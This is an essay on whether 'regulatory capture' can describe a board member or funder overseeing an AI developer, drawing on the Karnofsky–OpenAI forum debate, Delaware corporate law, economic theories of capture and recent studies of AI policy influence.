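# Regulatory capture when the overseer of an AI developer is a board member or funder

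## The question and the background it needs

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has bent its regulator to serve the industry's own ends. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes it as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. The regulator is normally a government agency, such as one that licenses banks or inspects aircraft.

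In November 2022, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the term "regulatory capture" to OpenAI in a discussion that involved no government agency. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed. Its founder had been a prominent donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation close to that movement, posted *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* (2022) to explain why he would wait some weeks or months before drawing lessons. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked for Karnofsky's eventual view of five parallels between FTX and OpenAI, the third of which was "Attempt at regulatory capture".

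Another commenter, Evan R. Murphy, could not see how the thread Wei Dai had linked was relevant, because it seemed to him to be about nepotistic hiring and conflicts of interest. A commenter called Ofer explained the background. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the grant-maker recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years in March 2017, and Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI later made Karnofsky's then fiancée and her sibling vice presidents. Ofer thought it plausible that the grant and the appointments were connected, and that OpenAI had hoped to influence how Karnofsky behaved as a director. Ofer also cited half a minute of a John Oliver monologue as evidence that companies sometimes hire regulators' relatives.

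Murphy asked who the "regulator" was. He had always heard "regulatory capture" used for companies capturing government regulators, though he allowed that it might extend to other overseers of a company, "such as its board or funder". Ofer answered that Karnofsky was in the regulator's position, since he had joined the board as part of an effort to reduce the risks of AI. Four months later, Karnofsky replied by asking, "Where's the regulator?" He called the label at best "a strained analogy" and said he knew of no sense in which OpenAI had captured him or anyone else.

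That is nearly the whole exchange, but it contains several disagreements. Karnofsky denied both that there was a regulator and that anybody was captured, and a reader could accept either denial and reject the other. Wei Dai wrote of an *attempt*, which OpenAI could have made without succeeding in swaying a director. Ofer claimed only that a motive was plausible. Nobody in the thread named a decision that Karnofsky had made differently because of the appointments. To assess these claims, a reader needs to know what a director or a funder can do to a company.

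### Boards, trustees and funders

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. The rules vary by state, and Delaware's matter most here because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board directs a corporation's business and affairs unless the corporation's charter provides otherwise. In practice, according to the state's *The Delaware Way*, the board sets and oversees long-term plans and hires and fires the executives. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Fan and Nguyen recount that OpenAI said he "was not consistently candid in his communications", but he was soon back in charge.

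One director has far less power than the board. Under the Delaware statute, the board normally acts by a majority vote of the directors present, and a meeting normally needs a majority of all directors to act. A lone director on a board of seven can ask questions, argue, vote and resign, but cannot order the company to do anything. However, a board can delegate most of its powers to a committee, even a committee of one. So when a company announces that a certain director will "oversee" part of its work, such as safety, that director may have the power to make decisions or may only be allowed to watch and comment.

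Directors have strong rights to information, but they may not use them. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*, a note from a law firm, reports a 2019 ruling in which Delaware's Court of Chancery affirmed that directors have "virtually unfettered rights" to inspect the records of the company they serve. Delaware's corporate statute also protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's own officers, and a director who never asks for anything else will see the company largely as its executives present it. Delaware expects directors to read such reports critically, but its courts generally enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence. A director can therefore be a lenient overseer for years without breaking the law, so a clean legal record tells us very little about whether a director was independent.

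By default, the law also requires company directors to act with loyalty and care toward the corporation and its stockholders. The holders of a majority of the shares can usually vote to remove a director, with or without a reason, but the general public has no vote.

A nonprofit board does much the same work, but for a charitable mission instead of stockholders. OpenAI was a nonprofit when Karnofsky joined its board. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Guide for Board Members of Charitable Organizations* (2022) tells directors to regard their duties as owed to the charitable mission at least as much as to the organisation, and sometimes more. It lists their powers as reasonable access to managers, internal information and the organisation's auditors and lawyers; the right to bring in outside advisers at the organisation's expense; and the authority to dismiss the chief executive.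 The State of New Hampshire's *Guidebook Non Profit Organizations* says that the board oversees management, not the other way round. Saying that a nonprofit's executives have captured its board means, roughly, that this relationship has been reversed.

Massachusetts and New Hampshire wrote these guides for their own charities, and neither state's rules govern OpenAI. However, the broad duties of care and loyalty are common to American nonprofit law, as is oversight by a public official. The Massachusetts office describes itself as the agency that protects the public's interest in what charities do. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring. One answer to Karnofsky's "where's the regulator?" is therefore that a state attorney general already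 had that role, though this isn't the answer Ofer had in mind.

In the loose sense, defined in Merriam-Webster's *Trustee*, a trustee is a member of a board that administers an institution's funds and directs its policy, and so is in effect a director. In the strict sense, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. According to the encyclopedia article *Trust (law)*, a person called the settlor transfers property to the trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries and account to them regularly, and a court can remove a trustee who breaches that duty.

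The power a trustee in the strict sense has over a company depends on what the trust owns. If it owns shares, the trustee has whatever votes come with them. Delaware law lets a company's charter give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, so a trustee who holds that class can choose part of the board without any say in the company's daily business. Anthropic, another AI developer, has a similar arrangement.

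A grant-making foundation gives money away, and a grant is the gift. The recipient doesn't repay it, and the giver gets no shares. Some grants come with a restriction, and the Massachusetts office tells charities to account for that money separately and to spend it only as the terms allow. Others are for "general support", the purpose that Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives for the OpenAI grant, and the recipient can spend those on any of its work. (The body that picks a grant and the body that pays for it may be different. Open Philanthropy recommended this one, and Good Ventures, a foundation, lists it among its own.)

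A grant by itself gives the funder no vote and no right to inspect the recipient's accounts. A funder can ask for these before it signs, as Open Philanthropy did when it made a board seat part of its deal with OpenAI. After that, the funder's main influence comes from deciding whether to give more money. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a fuller one before it decided whether to renew. How much influence this gives a funder depends on how badly the recipient needs the money. Karnofsky said in the forum thread that the grant was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and, he thought, never crucial to it.

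Some foundations both make grants and own part of a company. The OpenAI Foundation makes grants to other nonprofits, including a recent round of $40.5 million, and most of its wealth is a 26 percent stake in OpenAI's business. A "funder" of an AI company may therefore own part of the company, or may only be able to persuade it.

An *overseer* is a person or body charged with checking a developer's conduct on behalf of someone else, and the *developer* is the AI company that the overseer checks. A *private overseer* gets its power from a corporate charter, a contract or a grant, not from public law. The *beneficiary* is the person, group or purpose the overseer is meant to serve. Directors, trustees and funders can all be private overseers, but many aren't, because nobody has charged them with checking anything. For example, a foundation that pays for a research project and reads the final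 report is just a donor.

### Why the word matters

The label we give Ofer's story may seem unimportant, because it doesn't change whether the appointments happened or why OpenAI made them.

But calling an overseer "captured" accuses the developer of working to influence it and the overseer of failing the people it was there to serve. Murphy's first reading, a conflict of interest, is much milder. The Massachusetts guide treats conflicts as something a board member may run into simply by having a family, a business or a seat on another board. An honest person can have a conflict of interest and handle it well, but an overseer who has been captured has not handled it well.

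The word "capture" also implies a cause. Suppose that a safety-minded director sits on a developer's board for four years and the developer does nothing differently. The other directors may have outvoted her each time, the executives may have withheld information from her, or she may have looked at the plans and honestly thought them fine. To say that the developer captured her is to claim that the main explanation is that she went easy on the company because of something it did or because of her ties to it. That is a strong claim, and people often make it based on the outcome alone.

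People choose a remedy based on what they think the cause is, so mislabeling the cause does practical damage. For a conflict of interest, the Massachusetts office prescribes that the member disclose it to the whole board, then stay out of the room and the vote. An overseer who is merely weak needs more votes or better information. Neither remedy does much about capture, which is more likely to be fixed by changing who selects, pays and can remove the overseer. Giving a captured overseer more power makes that overseer more useful to the developer, while replacing an honest but powerless director leaves the new director powerless too.

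Defining "capture" too strictly also causes a problem. Directors, trustees and funders have some of the few means of stopping an AI company from the inside, and a developer has reasons to want them friendly, much as a bank wants a friendly examiner. If the term applies only to governments, a critic who sees the same thing happen on a board has to describe it without drawing on existing thinking about capture. Murphy's concession that the word might fit a board or a funder therefore deserves a proper answer.

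### An order for judging the claim

The forum argument stalled partly because participants were answering different questions. The questions depend on one another, so it helps to take them in order.

A claim of regulatory capture has to identify an overseer, a developer and a beneficiary. Murphy guessed that the overseer was either Open Philanthropy or OpenAI's board, while Ofer said that it was one man, Karnofsky. These three held different powers. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Karnofsky had one vote on that decision, and Open Philanthropy could decline to renew a grant. Anyone who claims that an overseer was too lenient has to name a power that the overseer actually held.

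The next step is to choose a definition of capture. Scholars use several, and they disagree about whether the industry must have intended the result or whether shared habits of thought are enough, even if no favours are exchanged. Evidence that would settle the question under one definition may be irrelevant under another. Without a stated definition, Karnofsky could reasonably complain that nobody had specified what he was accused of.

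It is worth tracing the influence only then, from what the developer did, to how that affected the overseer, to what the overseer did differently as a result. Ofer supplied the start of such a chain and guessed at the motive. The favour need not be a job for a relative. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI's benefit from the deal was Open Philanthropy's public backing. If he was right, the funder had put its own reputation behind the company it meant to watch, and would have found it awkward to criticise that company later.

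The last step in the chain is the hardest to observe. In a later forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one contributor said that it is hard to establish what a given director changed on any board. Directors also can't speak freely. Karnofsky wrote in the FTX thread that confidentiality requirements covered what he had learned on the board. Outsiders can often only estimate how likely it is that a director made a difference, and they should be suspicious of anyone who claims to know more.

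The last step is to rule out other explanations, which can only be done once there is a definite claim to compare them with. Ofer's story has an ordinary alternative. Dario Amodei, the fiancée's brother, was already a researcher at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy published its account of the grant, and companies regularly promote researchers without considering who sits on the board.

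## What economists and political scientists mean by regulatory capture

The scholars who first wrote about capture could easily have answered Karnofsky's question, "Where's the regulator?", because they were writing about government commissions with legal power over an industry. Later scholars also wrote about the capture of legislatures. They disagreed about how an industry captures a regulator, whether it has to do so intentionally, and what evidence would prove it.

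### Agencies that come to share the industry's view

The early writers mostly had one agency in mind, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to regulate the railroads. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised the railroad president Charles Perkins not to seek the repeal of the law that created it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote his letter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Olney reasoned that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for government supervision of the railroads, although that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He thought the railroads would do better to use the Commission than to destroy it, because he expected it to become more inclined with age to "take the business and railroad view of things".

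Sixty years later the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued, in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), that much of this had come true. (Marasmus is a wasting disease.) By then the Commission could control freight rates and decide which trucking companies might operate between states. Huntington argued that it had lost its other political supporters, relied on the railroads for support, and favoured them over competing forms of transport. Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described a general life cycle for regulatory commissions. A commission starts out with a public campaign behind it. The public then loses interest but the industry does not, and as the commission ages it gradually comes to protect the companies it deals with every day.

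Regulatory capture does not require bribery. To prove it, a historian would have to follow an agency's decisions over many years and show that they came to favour the industry. Huntington and Bernstein both relied on Olney's letter, and other writers have quoted it ever since. Carpenter and Moss think it is poor evidence because it records one interested lawyer's prediction, not what the Commission went on to do. Ofer's argument about OpenAI has the same weakness, since it relies on motive rather than conduct.

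### Regulation as something an industry acquires

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants from the start. He thought the account of honest agencies later going bad was too charitable. He wrote that regulation "is acquired by the industry", and argued that the industry benefits most from how it works.

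Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce. Unlike a company, a government can tax people and forbid a firm to open for business. An industry can therefore gain a great deal from a government that subsidises it, keeps out new competitors, holds back substitutes for its products or fixes prices. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply some of each. Consumers could too, but each of them loses only a little from a protective rule, so few bother to learn about it or organise against it. A small group of firms with a lot at stake will usually offer politicians more.

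In this theory, a regulator is anyone who can make or apply law. Stigler's examples were occupational licensing and state limits on truck weights, and Carpenter and Moss point out that legislatures were more responsible for these than agencies were.

Stigler's standard of proof was loose. He held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", so a researcher could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, and will usually find an organisation that represents them too.

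Carpenter and Moss cite the example of federal limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied. He presumed that they now liked the rule because the cost of complying would keep newcomers out. He may be right, but the rule could also have survived because American law is hard to change, because nobody got around to changing it, or because the public supported it.

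Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, corrected a different part of the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In Stigler's version, one group tends to win outright, but Peltzman pointed out that a politician who sets a price wants support from consumers as well as producers. He modeled that support as M(p, π), where p is the regulated price and π is the industry's profit. Support rises with profit because producers want higher profits, and falls with price because consumers want lower prices.

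Profit is highest at the price a monopolist would charge. Just below that price, a small increase adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys consumers, so a politician who wants the most support will set a lower price. The politician will also usually keep the price above the competitive level, because producers who get nothing have no reason to help. The politician chooses the price at which a slight increase would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from producers.

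In Peltzman's model, the industry gets some of what it wants but rarely all of it, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. A regulator who gives consumers a concession may still be favouring the industry, and an industry that profits from regulation may have got much less than it asked for.

In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), Ernesto Dal Bó describes two senses in which economists use the term. In the broad sense, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". This would include farmers winning a subsidy from a legislature. In the narrow sense, capture is the process by which regulated monopolies manipulate the state agencies that should be controlling them. Economists have modelled the narrow kind as a side deal in which the regulator hides what it knows in return for a reward.

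Both the broad and narrow senses of capture are about the state. The broad sense requires only that an interest group influenced the state. This makes it of little use as an accusation, because it covers an industry that persuaded a government to do something sensible. The narrow sense is closer to what people usually mean when they call an agency captured.

### A stricter definition

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators on the left and right blamed both on captured regulators. Carpenter and Moss, writing in the aftermath, found these claims plausible but mostly lacking solid evidence. They proposed a definition that is much harder to meet than Dal Bó's broad one. In their definition, regulatory capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the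 regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

The definition covers regulation "in law or application", so the regulator can be a legislature that writes a rule or an agency that enforces it. It also says "repeatedly", so a single bad decision doesn't count as capture. "Industry" is partly a shorthand, because Carpenter and Moss accept that a labour union or an activist group could also make a regulation serve its own interests. They also allow for different methods, so a company might use implicit bribes, threats of retaliation or social influence.

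They derive three standards of proof from it. Someone who claims capture should:

- give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that somebody else could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

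Suppose an aviation regulator stops requiring an inspection after airlines complain about the cost. A critic alleging capture first has to explain why the inspection was worth having. If it never found a fault, dropping it may have served the public well. The critic then has to show that the airlines' efforts made a difference, since the regulator might have dropped the inspection anyway because the legislature had cut its budget. The airlines' motive is the easiest thing to establish, but it is the weakest evidence. Carpenter and Moss quote a character of the novelist P. D. James, who remarks that every death would be suspicious "if one looked only at motive".

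The first standard is the easiest for critics to skip. It supplies the benchmark, the stated standard of conduct from which a captured overseer is said to have departed. Without it, nobody can tell whether a change in policy was a betrayal or an improvement. Carpenter and Moss don't say what the public interest is. It could be what citizens repeatedly vote for or what an economist's welfare calculation recommends, but a critic has to choose an account and defend it. For a private body, the benchmark may have to be something other than the public interest.

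Very few cases pass all three tests. The closest American example Carpenter and Moss can offer is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until Congress abolished it. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Even so, Carpenter and Moss think that proof of how far the airlines' own efforts influenced the Board's policy "remains elusive". Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, that they admit this in a footnote.

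If even the best-known case doesn't clearly meet this standard, calling an overseer captured on thin evidence is a strong claim. But failing to prove capture is only weak evidence that an overseer was independent.

### How much capture, and in which direction

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, whereas older writers tended to treat an agency as either captured or not. Carpenter and Moss's main distinction is based on how capture affects the public. Under *weak capture*, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with regulation than without it. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency.

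A footnote in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter of the book, defines strong and weak capture in symbols. B is the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss caused by capture, and η the lowest net benefit that would make the regulation worth keeping. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below η, and weak when it stays above. Suppose a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and η is zero. If capture causes a loss of 25, the public is still 15 ahead and the capture is weak, but a loss of 50 leaves the public 10 behind, which makes it strong.

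The labels "strong" and "weak" describe the damage done and are an unreliable guide to how far the regulator gave in to the industry. If the benefits had been only 62, a loss of 3 would have been enough for strong capture, even though the industry had barely influenced the regulator. A regulator could also act entirely for the industry and still be only weakly captured, as long as the public happened to benefit. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from some weak capture and that strong capture is rare.

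They also distinguish two kinds of capture by what the industry wants. In *entry-barrier capture*, the kind Stigler described, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. In *corrosive capture*, firms get rules weakened or enforced less. A critic who alleges entry-barrier capture has to point to a rule that blocks rivals, while one who alleges corrosive capture has to point to a rule that was removed, never adopted or not enforced.

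Carpenter and Moss mention two possible examples of corrosion. In one, two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts. In the other, banks choose their markets or legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator. Carpenter and Moss are warier of the term when elected politicians deregulate openly, since voters have then had a say. An agency that quietly stops enforcing its own rules fits the definition better.

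The remedies differ as well. Stigler and his followers tended to conclude that governments should abolish captured regulation. That makes sense if the regulation exists to keep out competitors, but much less if the industry's aim was to escape regulation, because abolition would give the industry what it wanted. For strong corrosive capture, Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole regulatory framework. In their closing chapter they cite France, which replaced its national medicines regulator after a drug scandal.

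In a chapter of the same book, Judge Richard Posner says he would prefer to drop the term. He thinks regulation has changed too much since the 1970s, and that companies now mostly try to make rules cheaper to comply with instead of using them against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agree with him about the change but keep the term because, they say, their definition is broad enough to cover both.

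### Cultural capture and the problem of intent

James Kwak's chapter in the book is about a subtler process called *cultural capture*. As Moss and Carpenter describe it, regulators absorb an industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they believe they are serving the public when they advance the industry's agenda. The regulator is still a public agency with ordinary legal powers, but there is no payment to find, and its staff may not realize that anything has gone wrong.

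Kwak proposes three ways for this to happen. Regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people they think have higher status, and people in their social networks. According to Wallach, staff moving between agency and industry can create the sense of a shared group, and empathy or a wish to avoid conflict can make personal relationships influential. Kwak developed the idea with financial regulators in mind. He concedes that it is hard to know whether their deregulatory decisions were clearly against the public interest given what people knew at the time.

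He also concedes that cultural capture may not meet the definition used by his editors, Carpenter and Moss, who make no exception for it. Their definition requires that the policy advance the firms' interests at the public's expense and that the firms deliberately set out to achieve this. A general change in the intellectual climate doesn't count unless firms worked to bring it about for their own benefit.

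The editors' definition requires intent on the industry's part, but it allows that the regulator may not be fully aware of the influence. A bank that invites its examiners to friendly conferences to soften them could therefore capture an examiner who never notices. If another examiner picks up the same attitudes from years of ordinary contact with bankers who weren't trying to influence anyone, she has not been captured under this definition, even if she makes the same decisions and the public suffers the same harm.

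That is a serious objection to the intent requirement. Someone who cares mainly about the harm will want a word that covers both examiners. Intent is also hard to prove, since companies rarely write down that they are trying to make a regulator too lenient. Carpenter and Moss admit that their strict standard may lead them to miss some capture, but reply that "over-diagnosis is currently far more common".

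Several chapters of their book support this reply. In one, Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examine the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. They find essentially no evidence that established stations had shut out competitors, although later scholars had treated the decision as a classic case of this. Wallach recounts that radio engineers, set manufacturers and amateurs had their own reasons to oppose expansion, and that some broadcasters were among its strongest supporters.

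Christopher Carrigan found that the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill, put energy production first largely because voters and elected legislators wanted it to. Capture had seemed an obvious explanation because some of the agency's officials had taken bribes and excessive gifts. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that changes of political leadership and public attention to mine safety affected its enforcement beyond anything the industry did.

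These cases show that experts have called agencies captured too quickly. They don't show how often this happens, because the editors collected them for a book about that mistake. Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms, since nobody can write a case study of capture that went unnoticed. The reply is also about which error is more common, and a reader might care more about which does more damage. Calling a sound agency captured could lead a government to abolish useful rules, while overlooking a captured one could leave the public unprotected.

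I think the intent requirement makes more sense for assigning blame than for choosing remedies. A company that deliberately set out to sway its regulator did something wrong, and the word "captured" conveys that. But the remedies Kwak favours, such as independent experts and official devil's advocates inside an agency, could help whether or not the industry meant harm. A critic who can show unconscious influence but no intent can say so and still recommend the same changes.

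Wallach, by contrast, worries that the idea of cultural capture lets critics explain away disagreement, since they can treat any official who accepts an industry's argument as a victim of its influence. He sees the same problem in another of the book's chapters, Susan Webb Yackee's study of rules made by the Department of Transportation between 2002 and 2005. The chapter infers capture where business took a large and sustained part in the process and consistently got its way. In Wallach's view, her data can't distinguish capture from businesses "winning arguments legitimately". The first of the book's three standards is meant to ensure that studies make this distinction, but Yackee's chapter doesn't make it.

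### How AI researchers use the term

Writing about regulatory capture in AI mostly treats the government as the regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to regulatory capture, because officials who know they lack expertise will seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture in arguing against a centralised government regulator, and adds that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one". Although the paper is about private governance, the captured party in this argument is a public agency.

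Wei and colleagues found that most commentators on AI governance use "regulatory capture" in Stigler's sense, in which leading companies support strict rules such as licensing to block newcomers. They also doubt that some warnings about capture are sincere, since companies sometimes accuse others of it when it suits their own interests. Their own, wider definition requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular mechanisms, of which they list 15. Intent is not a separate test, although they describe capture as something companies seek and obtain.

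Their study was an early attempt to find out what this influence looks like in practice. In January and February 2024, the lead author held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The lead author asked them what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed them a table of influence mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

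*Agenda-setting* came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems policymakers discuss and how they think about them, for example by promoting a company's own safety practices as the default for future law. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. The status of industry figures, which is one of Kwak's three mechanisms, came up in seven.

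Unlike the commentators, most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none (corrosive capture). Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

Interviews like these can show which channels of influence informed people notice and consider important, but not how often companies use each channel or whether it works. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewees were partly responding to a list the researchers had drawn up. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it was.

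Their interviewees named 14 goals that would serve the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, far more than any other goal, and the rest ranged from innovation to community empowerment. This result bears directly on the first standard of proof, because people who disagree this much about what regulation is for will also disagree about whether an industry has diverted it.

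Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach much more alarming conclusions by a different method. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge.

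The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts had collected while discussing the subject. They took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. A search returned 24,629 results, which they narrowed to 683 relevant Reuters articles and then to 181, from which they sampled the 75. Two team members separately read and labelled each article.

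The experts' articles yielded 79 instances, about 3.2 each, and the Reuters articles yielded 170, about 2.3 each. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but in 3 percent of those from Reuters. The *revolving door*, in which people move between government and industry jobs, appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen, so the combined total of 249 is hard to generalize beyond the sample.

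The labels were hard to apply, too. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles. For another 44 they agreed on at least one mechanism, and for 35 on none. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to produce a final list, but the initial disagreement suggests that a different pair of readers might have produced a different one.

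A larger problem is that the definition of an instance is too broad. The 27 mechanisms include disregarding existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do, and complaining in public about unfair rules. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't thereby changed how any regulator behaves, though it may deserve punishment. By Carpenter and Moss's standards, most of the 249 instances would at best be evidence that the industry acted. The critic would still have to show that policy moved against the public interest and that the industry's action helped cause this.

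Birhane and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They call the study "primarily descriptive and interpretive" and say that it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Yet they conclude that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture", and they urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency. The study can support the more modest claim that news reports describe AI companies using a wide range of tactics and often justifying them in similar terms. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

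Neither study offers much help with a private overseer. Wei and colleagues have a category called "private regulator capture" for private organisations that serve regulatory functions, such as auditors and bodies that set technical standards. They say that companies can capture these bodies in much the same way as government agencies, and one interviewee worried that AI auditors were mixing with industry figures at events. However, they classify this as an indirect channel, which counts as capture only if the private body then influences public policy. Their framework would not cover an auditor whose leniency towards a developer had no effect on any law or agency.

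In the list that Birhane and colleagues use, the targets of influence are mostly public officials and authorities. Private bodies appear chiefly as a means of influence, as when companies set standards through a favourable consortium and exclude other interested parties. Birhane's team and Wei's team both set out to study government policy, so their omission of boards and funders doesn't show that the term "regulatory capture" can't apply to those groups. Wei's team did interview grant-makers at a technology foundation, but as experts on policy, not as possible targets of capture.

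## Who is the regulator, who is regulated, and for whose sake

Researchers who study fair-trade labels and factory inspections have had to ask who the regulator is when it isn't a government, because in those fields one private body often writes the rules and another checks whether anyone follows them.

### Three roles instead of two

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the usual picture of regulation as a relationship between a regulator and the company it regulates. In this model, the *regulator* adopts a rule, the *target* is whoever has to change its behaviour, and the *intermediary* works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to bring that change about. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors to monitor all imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors who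 help monitor it.

The regulator can also be private. Fairtrade International sets standards for producers and contracts with a certifier, FLOCERT, to audit them. The model "is not limited to the activities of regulatory agencies, or even of the state", according to AAPSS's *About this issue* (2017), the introduction to the journal issue in which the model appeared.

Under this model, we can't dismiss Ofer's story about OpenAI just because it involves no government. But the regulator could be the director, the whole board, the body that chose the director, or the funder.

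If the funder is the regulator, it wants the developer to act more safely, and the director is its intermediary, with access the funder lacks. If the board is the regulator, it regulates the executives, and the director is one of its members. If a trust or a group of shareholders chose the directors in order to control the company, that body is the regulator and the board is its intermediary.

Ofer identified the director, Karnofsky, as the regulator. He fits the role least well of the candidates, because one director normally can't make a rule for the company. But Ofer's choice isn't absurd. Abbott and colleagues point out that an intermediary who has to interpret a broad rule can end up acting as a second regulator, and a director whose only instruction is to look after "safety" has to decide what safety requires.

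The model fits companies only loosely. Abbott and colleagues designed it for regulation by rules, including voluntary standards, and a funder that takes a board seat may never write down a rule. A director also belongs to the developer, which is the target. The model allows for such overlaps, as in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where an industry association regulates its own members. According to Abbott and colleagues, whether an overlap makes regulation better or worse depends on the formal structure and the relationships in each case.

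### What each candidate can do

The table below compares the four candidates in an ordinary Delaware company. It applies when the body that chose the director owns shares and the funder owns none. A charter or contract can change most of the entries.

| Power | One director | The whole board | Shareholders who chose the director | Funder without shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Can inspect company records for purposes related to the role | Can also order executives to report | Can inspect a limited set of records, and may learn more from the director | Whatever the grant agreement provides |
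| Vote or veto | Usually one vote | Decides by majority | Can elect and remove the director, but can't vote on daily business | None |
| Removing executives | Can only propose it | Yes | Only by persuading or replacing directors | No |
| Withholding money | One vote on spending | Controls spending | Can refuse to invest more | Can refuse another grant |
| Leaving | Can resign at any time | Members can resign, but the company must have a board | Can sell the shares if there is a buyer | Can end the relationship when the grant does |
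| Speaking publicly | Must keep company information confidential | Can decide what the company discloses | Free to criticise, but not to publish what the director learned in confidence | Free to criticise, within the terms of the grant |

Directors have much better access to information than anyone else outside management. Under the Delaware statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company that refuses to show a director its records has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. A stockholder has to make a written demand under oath and explain what the records are for. Even then, a court will usually order the company to produce only certain documents, such as board minutes, materials the board received and three years of annual financial statements.

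Stockholders may learn more about a company through a director they chose. In a ruling discussed in Cal Corporate Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013), Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote that when everyone understands that a director represents a stockholder, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. A 1993 opinion from the same court seems to conflict with this.

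This sharing has limits. A director's duty of loyalty includes keeping the company's information confidential, according to vLex's *Directors and Unfettered Rights*. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2016) adds that a company in a direct dispute with the stockholder may be able to withhold some information about that dispute from the director. These rulings are about investors, so a grant-maker without shares shouldn't rely on them and would do better to write any right to information into the grant agreement.

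Choosing directors doesn't give a stockholder the power to fire executives. *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a ruling that a stockholder cannot remove an officer directly unless the company's charter allows it. The court reasoned that removing an officer is a business decision, which belongs to the board. Shareholders who want a new chief executive therefore have to work through the directors.

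A director can resign by giving notice, but then loses the right to inspect the company's records, according to a 2012 decision summarised in Morris James' *Books and Records*. A director who resigns in protest therefore gives up the best means of finding out whether the protest was justified.

Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* also allows the charter to give some directors more votes than others. A critic therefore has to read the charter before deciding how much one director could have done.

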